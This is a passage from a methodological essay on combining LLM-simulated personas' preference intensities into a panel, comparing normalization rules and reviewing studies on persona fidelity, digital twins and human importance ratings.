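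Even if both of these hold, the judge's scale may only reproduce stereotypes of who feels strongly. A model might rate young people as caring intensely about the climate and pensioners about immigration, or women as having stronger feelings than men about everything. In Robbins's caste example, a judge who believed that one caste had ten times the capacity for satisfaction would put everyone on a single consistent scale, but it would be badly wrong. The people who write most about an issue are often the ones who feel most strongly about it, so a model could also exaggerate the feelings of the groups they belong to.

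These errors don't average out, because personas share them. Suppose 55 of 100 personas prefer x by 1 and 45 prefer y by 1, so x leads by 0.10 on average. If the model's estimate for each persona were off by about 30% in a random direction, the average would be off by only about 0.03, and x would almost certainly stay ahead. But if the model overestimated the strength of all 45 opponents' preferences by 30%, y would win by 0.035.

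Using a single judge therefore avoids mixing the units of several models, but it does less to establish comparability. The intensities are still in one model's units, which another model might not share.

### Anchoring to a shared outcome

Another approach is to pick an anchor, a change that should be worth about the same to everyone, and scale each persona's utilities so that the anchor counts as 1. If the anchor is receiving $1,000, the developer divides a persona's utilities by the gap between "you receive $1,000" and "nothing changes". This cancels the effect of the persona's overall noise, as range normalization does. Adding paraphrases or catastrophes to the list of outcomes also doesn't change the weights, but a persona's weight still changes if it comes to value the anchor differently.

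Unfortunately, the value of $1,000 depends on income, which census profiles include. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, $1,000 is worth nearly ten times as much to someone with an income of $20,000 as to someone with $200,000. Setting both gains to 1 then gives the richer persona nearly ten times the weight it should have. The economist Peter Hammond called using money as a stand-in for welfare "almost certainly unethical", and Coakley, who quotes him, adds that this was perhaps too diplomatic.

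Offering each persona 5% of its income would fix the problem if utility is logarithmic in income, but not if satisfaction levels off faster. With a utility of −1/income, for example, a 5% rise is still worth ten times as much to a persona with a tenth of the income. Choosing the curve means deciding how much extra money matters to rich people relative to poor people, which is the comparison Robbins said we could not observe.

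Caradonna and Raines show that money can mislead even when everyone faces the same prices. They consider three households, one with twice the income of the others, and two taxes that raise equal revenue. They measure each household's welfare as the amount of money that would buy the same satisfaction at fixed reference prices. On this measure, the taxes cause total losses of 1.55 and 1.31, so the second looks better. But these figures don't measure the households' losses in a common unit. If the unit is instead an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax is better. The richer household spends most of its money on the good that the first tax hits, and measuring in money gives its losses more weight.

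To give personas a common unit without using money, we need a gap between two shared outcomes, such as a day of severe pain and an ordinary day. Assuming that being dead is equally good or bad for everyone gives them only a common zero point, because it compares levels. Even with a shared gap, a stoic persona and an anxious one may differ about the pain because it really is worse for one of them, and anchoring would remove that difference.

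A persona's weight is also less certain when its anchor gap is small. With an error of about 0.05 in each fitted utility, as in the earlier estimate, the error in a gap is about 0.07. That makes the weight uncertain by about 14% if the gap is 0.5, and by about 35% if it is 0.2. A very large gap is also hard to measure, because the persona gives the same answer every time. Using several anchors with moderate gaps would reduce the error and show whether the anchors agree. If anchoring on $1,000 gives one persona twice another's weight, but anchoring on a day without pain gives it half the other's, no single factor puts the two personas on a common scale.

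### Asking whose gain is larger

The developer could also describe two people and a change for each, then, without a persona prompt, ask the model which person gains more. The model answers every comparison in the same voice, so differences in how decisively the personas speak no longer affect the answer.

These answers can set the scale factors. Suppose x is 3 units above y in Ann's fitted utilities, and z is 1.5 units above w in Ben's. If the model's answers indicate that the two gains are equal, Ben's scale factor must be twice Ann's. To find a matching pair, the developer could fix Ann's change and search a list of Ben's changes, ordered by his utilities, halving the list after each round. Linking 100 personas takes 99 searches. At seven rounds per search and 20 answers per round, that is about 14,000 answers, compared with nearly 13 million to fit the panel's utilities.

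The answers can also be checked for consistency. If Ben's factor is twice Ann's and Carla's is 1.5 times Ben's, a direct comparison should put Carla's at three times Ann's. Different pairs of changes for the same two people should also give the same ratio. Failing either check would mean that the model has no single scale, or that its scale doesn't match the spacing of the personas' own utilities. Passing both would show that the model is consistent, but it could still be prejudiced.

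Direct questions make stereotypes easier to find, because the developer can change one trait, such as gender, and see whether the judgement changes. But this doesn't show which judgement is right. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to call everyone's interests equal or to side with the disadvantaged, so its answers could reflect that training. And the model's own values, which the panel was supposed to replace, would determine how much weight everyone else's values get.

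Human judges would avoid that last problem. Setting 99 ratios takes so few questions that a group of real people could answer them, or at least review the model's answers. Robbins would call the result a convention, but he did not object to conventions that people adopt openly.

### Keeping the rankings that every plausible scale supports

None of these methods gives exact scale factors, but exactness may be unnecessary. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability of utilities and none at all. Many judgements need something in between. For example, we can be confident that the burning of Rome did more harm to other Romans than good to Nero without knowing exactly how to compare their feelings.

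Sen's approach allows a set of possible choices of scale factors and ranks x above y only if x has the higher total under every choice in the set. If the set contains every choice of positive factors, the only rankings left are those that no persona opposes. If it contains just one choice, every pair is ranked except exact ties. Narrowing the set may add rankings but never reverses one.

Suppose 80 of 100 personas prefer x by 1 and the other 20 prefer y by 1. x stays ahead as long as no persona's factor is four or more times another's. If the split is 60 to 40, that limit falls to 1.5. In general, x is ahead if the supporters' total gain, divided by the opponents' total loss, exceeds the largest ratio the developer considers plausible between any two personas' factors. In the two-persona panel, a developer who is sure only that persona 2's factor is between 3 and 5.5 times persona 1's can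 still choose *b*. If the plausible range is 2 to 6, *a*, *b* and *c* remain possible, but *d* and *e* don't.

The set could include the factors from range normalization, several anchors, and direct judgements by different models. Weighted averages of these factors don't need separate checks, because if x has the higher total under each of two sets of factors, it also has the higher total under any weighted average of the two. Evidence from profiles can narrow the set further by excluding factors that make the licence plate matter more than the clinic. Economists still work on incomplete rankings of this kind. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) propose a social criterion based on a set of evaluation functions, for problems such as pandemics and global environmental policy where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

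Incomplete rankings are hard to train on. Setting the target for every unsettled pair to 50%, as a developer might do when two rules disagree, can contradict the settled pairs. Suppose persona 2's factor is between 4 and 6 times persona 1's. Then *a* always ranks above *d*, but *c* could rank above or below either of them. Targets of 50% for *c* against *a* and for *c* against *d* imply that all three are equally good, while the target for *a* against *d* implies that *a* is better. The developer could leave the unsettled pairs out of training, but the model would then rely on its original preferences for those pairs. A more consistent option is to choose one set of factors from the middle of the plausible range, train on the resulting averages, and publish a list of the pairs whose order depends on that choice.

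## Evidence on intensities elicited from language models

A developer who wants to add up gains across a panel needs evidence that the personas' intensities are meaningful. A persona should show the same relative intensities whether it answers pairwise questions, gives ratings, chooses between lotteries or plays a game. Giving a persona the profile of someone who cares more about an issue should widen the gaps between its utilities. The personas with the widest gaps should also represent the people who care most. Recent experiments test some of these conditions, though mostly for other purposes.

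### Personas with known priorities

One way to test personas is to choose their priorities in advance and see whether their choices reveal those priorities. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 profiles in ordinary language that differ in how much the persona values money, equality and the environment, and in whether the money is its own, another player's or both. All except one correspond to target weights that add up to 1. A persona that balances its own income against the environment, for example, has a target of one half for each. Personas that want more inequality have a negative weight on equality. The remaining profile describes someone who values none of these things, so it has no target.

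Each persona played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In one game, players contributed to a shared good; in another, they risked a loss if they contributed too little; and in the third, they exploited a resource that could collapse. Their choices also helped or harmed the environment, and these effects were recorded separately from earnings. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the personas played 100 of them ten times each so that the variation in their choices could be measured.

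Abels and colleagues estimated each persona's weights together with its noise, short-sightedness, habit of repeating itself and rate of random lapses. They also gave the personas 15 one-off choice tasks, such as dividing tokens with a stranger, and estimated weights separately from those. The estimates correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tasks. The table shows average estimates for some of the targets.

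| Priority | Target weight | Estimate, games | Estimate, one-off tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Equality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In the games, the models reproduced extreme priorities well but did not clearly separate the ones in between. Personas meant to give money a third of the weight looked almost the same, on average, as those meant to give it half. These averages combine profiles that differ in other ways, so individual profiles may be easier to tell apart. The estimated weights predicted choices in new scenarios better than the target weights did, even when Abels and colleagues refitted the noise and other behavioural settings to suit the targets. This suggests that the departures from the targets were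 not just errors in the fit.

This kind of blurring is a problem for a panel because many real people have mixed priorities. Normalization can't correct it because it doesn't change the relative sizes of a persona's preferences.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested a single trait, attitude to risk, at several strengths. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that played the citizens in the simulated assembly. It chose among nine numbered places to look for food, with higher numbers offering larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. Personas with cautious, neutral and risk-seeking profiles chose places 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2 on average. These averages are in the right order, but the profiles describe attitudes in words, so we can't say how much bolder the risk-seeking persona should have been.

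### Priorities without a common scale

Weights that add up to 1 show how a persona's priorities compare, but not how much it cares overall. Abels and colleagues set the total to 1 because a persona's choices can't determine it, just as they can't determine the scale of a Thurstonian fit. A persona that cares more about everything gets the same weights but a higher precision, which measures how consistent its choices are.

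Abels and colleagues estimated precision separately for every persona, model and game, but they don't report the values by persona. Those values could show whether choice noise varies between personas, though even a clear difference in precision could come from either noise or concern.

Okada and colleagues' results suggest that some profiles produce more variable behaviour than others. They ran each profile as at least 200 agents. The agents' average positions had a standard deviation of 0.88 with the cautious profile, 0.52 with the neutral one and 0.60 with the risk-seeking one. Some of this variation may be due to luck, because the agents had to learn the risks from experience.

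The 24 profiles weren't designed to differ in overall concern, but their wording makes them differ. The purely environmental persona is described as caring "deeply" and the purely self-interested one only as caring, yet each has a target weight of 1. Even the persona that values nothing must have estimated weights that add up to 1, so its indifference can appear only as low precision or frequent lapses.

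The method used to normalize weights doesn't change the preferences they describe for one person, but it can change the average across a panel. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses both weights that add up to 1 and weights whose squares add up to 1, and notes that they describe the same preferences. If one persona cares only about money, its weight on money is 1 under either method. A persona that cares equally about money and the environment has a weight of 0.5 on each when the weights add up to 1, and 0.71 on each when their squares do. Switching from the first method to the second therefore gives that persona 41% more influence on the average.

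### Asking in different ways

The three models' preferences also depended on how Abels and colleagues measured them. Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in the one-off tasks, but almost no weight in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because the difference remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

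Profiles did not remove these inconsistencies. The persona meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.95 in the one-off tasks, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Still, the weights in one game usually predicted those in another about as well as the targets did, and for money and the environment they predicted them better than weights from the one-off tasks did. This suggests that the personas have fairly stable priorities across games, which the simpler one-off tasks capture less well. The pairwise questions used for Thurstonian utilities are more like the one-off tasks than the games.

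Mazeika and colleagues compared models' pairwise choices with their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the two methods agree about the favourite, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers it.

Consistent pairwise answers are weak evidence of strong motivation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but according to the paper's title, these preferences did not become incentives.

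Small additions to a prompt can greatly change choice frequencies. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) gave the same three models a game in which both players benefit if either one cooperates, but cooperating is costly. The prompt stated what percentage of the community considered cooperation good. As this percentage rose, the models generally cooperated less, as if they expected the other player to cooperate. When the prompt added that the player cared about money, conformity and acting on its stated beliefs, cooperation generally rose with the percentage instead.

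Without this addition, cooperation also tended to jump more when the percentage changed slightly. A census profile similarly lists facts about a person but not which ones matter to them. If personas respond in the same way, adding a sentence about a person's motives could make the personas' answers steadier, which would increase their weight in a raw average.

No published study appears to compare ratings, choice frequencies and lotteries for the same personas. Such a study could rescale all three sets of utilities to a 0 to 1 range and check whether they agree. If they don't, the method of asking could determine which outcome wins, as in the earlier example with choice frequencies and lotteries.

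### What pairwise answers can hide

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict from indifference. You face conflict if you can't decide whether to save your mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley, and indifference if the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. You might choose at random in both cases, and a standard fit would then assign equal utility to the two options each time.

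One approach models a person as having several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, that they can't always combine into one judgement. Standard models such as Bradley–Terry are a special case that reduces these priorities to a single score and treats any indecision as noise.

Conflict can distort intensities as well as hide them. If you are indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one should settle the choice. But someone torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may be equally torn if there are 2,000 strangers. If a persona chooses at random both times, its answers imply that the extra 1,000 lives are worth nothing. Yet the same persona might always save 2,000 strangers over 1,000 when asked directly. No single set of utilities can match all these answers, so the fitted utilities may understate the value of the extra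 lives.

Pairwise questions can also miss preferences about patterns of decisions. Suppose a persona wants hospitals in Ohio and Texas to get equal shares of new scanners. If we ask which state should get one scanner, it may choose either, and we would conclude that it doesn't care. But it might object strongly if the AI chose Ohio every time. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single decisions can't reveal the strongest preferences of this kind. A panel could detect some of them if its outcome list included entries such as "Ohio and Texas receive equal numbers of scanners".

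Flanigan and Si simulated learning one person's preferences and found that forced choices caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Allowing people to report indecision could greatly reduce the number of questions needed. A developer could let personas answer "I can't decide" or "I don't care". This would also help test Mazeika and colleagues' assumption that a model that always answers A is indifferent.

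### Agreement with real people

Even a consistent persona may not resemble the person it represents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies on topics such as politics, privacy and hiring algorithms. Each twin's prompt contained its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The table compares these twins with simpler alternatives.

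| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close two answers are on the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The full survey made almost no difference to accuracy, but it improved the correlation, which measures whether twins capture how people differ on the same question. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. For prompts with only demographic information, which resemble the census profiles of the simulated assembly, the figure is about 2%.

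Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. But Peng and colleagues point out that this correlation was calculated across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure without any information about the individual. Nearly everyone would prefer $1,000 to an asteroid impact, for example, so a twin that reproduces only what most people want will match almost anyone across a varied list. A panel's personas also need to capture how people differ.

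Neither correlation shows whether people with strong preferences have twins with strong preferences, since correlations don't depend on scale. A direct test would measure how widely each person's answers vary across comparable questions, then check whether people whose answers vary more have twins whose answers vary more. Peng and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could try this.

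Psychologists use a related test, called metric invariance, to check whether the same difference in an underlying trait, such as extraversion, produces the same difference in answers in two groups. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) applies this test to the personality scores of people and their digital twins. A similar test could check whether personas from different groups express the same strength of preference in the same way.

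Peng and colleagues found that the twins' mistakes about individuals don't fully cancel out in the average. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying only ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't remove this shared error.

The intensity a simulated persona expresses may come from the model's own defaults. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) simulated people's preferences between designs and found that personas with no described features answered very similarly to personas with detailed demographics and personalities.

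### When personas differ too little

Peng and colleagues also found that answers varied less between the twins than between people. This is a measure of how much respondents disagree about one outcome, whereas range and variance normalization divide by the spread within one person, or how far apart that person places different outcomes. Personas in a panel can differ too little from each other even if every persona has strong preferences.

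More distinctive profiles can increase the spread between personas, but the result may not match the spread between people. In Okada and colleagues' foraging task, the standard deviation of average positions was 1.36 for people, 0.70 for the model's agents without profiles, and 1.89 for its agents with the three risk profiles. The last figure depends on which profiles the researchers wrote and how many agents had each.

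Compressing the differences between personas can hide the effect of normalization. In the earlier panel of two personas, *a* won without normalization, *b* won with range normalization and *c* won with variance normalization. Suppose the language model moves each persona's utility for every outcome halfway towards the panel's average.

| Outcome | Utility, persona 1 | Utility, persona 2 | Total, not normalized | Total, range | Total, variance |
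|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3.75 | 1.25 | **5.0** | **1.98** | **4.86** |
| *b* | 3.43 | 1.28 | 4.7 | 1.91 | 4.72 |
| *c* | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1.72 |
| *d* | 3.38 | 1.13 | 4.5 | 1.78 | 4.37 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now *a* wins under all three rules. The raw totals are the same as before, because moving personas towards their average doesn't change the average. But persona 2 now shares much of persona 1's preference for *a*, *b* and *d*, so giving it more weight no longer helps *c* as much. The personas' spreads are also more alike, so their scale factors differ less. A developer who saw this result might conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter, even though it would matter for the people the panel represents.

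Raw averages avoid this distortion only if the personas move towards the true average. If they move towards the model's own preferences, the target does too. For example, if each persona keeps only 20% of its person's difference from the model, the raw average is 80% the model's utilities and 20% the people's. Normalization doesn't remove the model's share. Exaggerating the differences between personas wouldn't help much either, because the correlations Peng and colleagues found are so low that most of the exaggerated differences would be error.

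Too little spread within one persona is easier to correct, since range and variance normalization cancel any uniform shrinking of its utilities.

### CoVal and human ratings of importance

To judge whether personas have realistic intensities, we need to know how strongly people say they feel. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) provide one benchmark in *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI. They asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what they wanted from a chatbot's answers to sensitive questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each of up to 20 questions, participants ranked four answers and rated six criteria from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria. A positive rating means the answer should meet the criterion, a negative one means it should not, and the size shows how much the participant cares.

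The ratings remove the need to infer intensity from inconsistent choices, but they don't make intensities comparable between people. One participant may give 10 to anything important, while another saves 10 for matters of life and death. Hitzig and colleagues average the ratings without rescaling them for each person, so participants who use the ends of the scale have more influence.

Their scoring method multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore counts for 10, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

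To test the scores, they asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the questions. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, and more often when the scores were further apart. The scores put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking.

A simpler version of the dataset keeps only about four popular and compatible criteria per question and weights them equally. It matched the crowd's order for 76% of pairs. The ratings help choose these criteria, but also using them as weights made no clear difference. Weighting may matter for a panel comparing things whose stakes differ far more, such as kayaks and asteroid impacts.

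Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to score five models from the GPT-5 family. All five scored above 50%, and the models that reason before answering scored higher than their chat versions. These scores measure whether a model's answers satisfy the crowd, not whether the model can predict how strongly each person feels. No published test appears to check whether models can reproduce individual participants' ratings.

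Researchers could already use CoVal to measure how much normalization matters for real people. If the released ratings can be grouped by participant, they could divide each participant's ratings by their range or typical size, recalculate the scores and count how often the best answer changes. Since a rating of 0 means the participant doesn't care, they wouldn't need to subtract each participant's average first.

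### An experiment to compare the rules

No published experiment appears to compare normalization rules on a simulated panel, either. A fairly small one could use 100 people, a persona for each, and 20 outcomes. The people would rate every outcome from −10 to 10, and each persona would compare all 190 pairs of outcomes 20 times. This would give 3,800 answers per persona and 380,000 in total, about three times the number needed for one persona on the full list of 373 outcomes.

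The researchers would first average the personas' utilities in three ways, without normalization, with range normalization and with variance normalization, and count how many of the 190 pairs change order between rules. Sampling error alone would reorder some pairs. To estimate how many, they could split each persona's answers into two halves, fit utilities to each half, and count the pairs that change order between halves under the same rule. The choice of rule matters if, within each half, switching rules reorders clearly more pairs than switching halves does under the same rule.

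They would then repeat the comparison with the people's own ratings. If the rules disagree more for people than for personas, the simulation is probably losing real differences in intensity. They would also use the ratings to check whether people with more widely spread preferences have personas with more widely spread utilities. With 100 people, a correlation above about 0.2 between the two spreads would be unlikely by chance. It could still reflect a habit of giving extreme ratings if the profiles reveal that habit, so the profiles shouldn't include answers from similar rating scales.

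As a final test, the researchers could write three new versions of the profiles for 20 of the personas. In one, the persona would care much more than most people about all the outcomes. In another it would care much less, and in the third it would only speak more bluntly. This would take another 228,000 answers. If fitted utilities measure intensity, the first change should widen the gaps between a persona's utilities, the second should narrow them, and the third should leave them about the same.

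If the rules give the same result for both the people and the personas, the developer can use any of them for that list. If the results differ and the personas' spreads don't follow those of real people, there is no good reason to think the raw average reflects what is at stake for each person.
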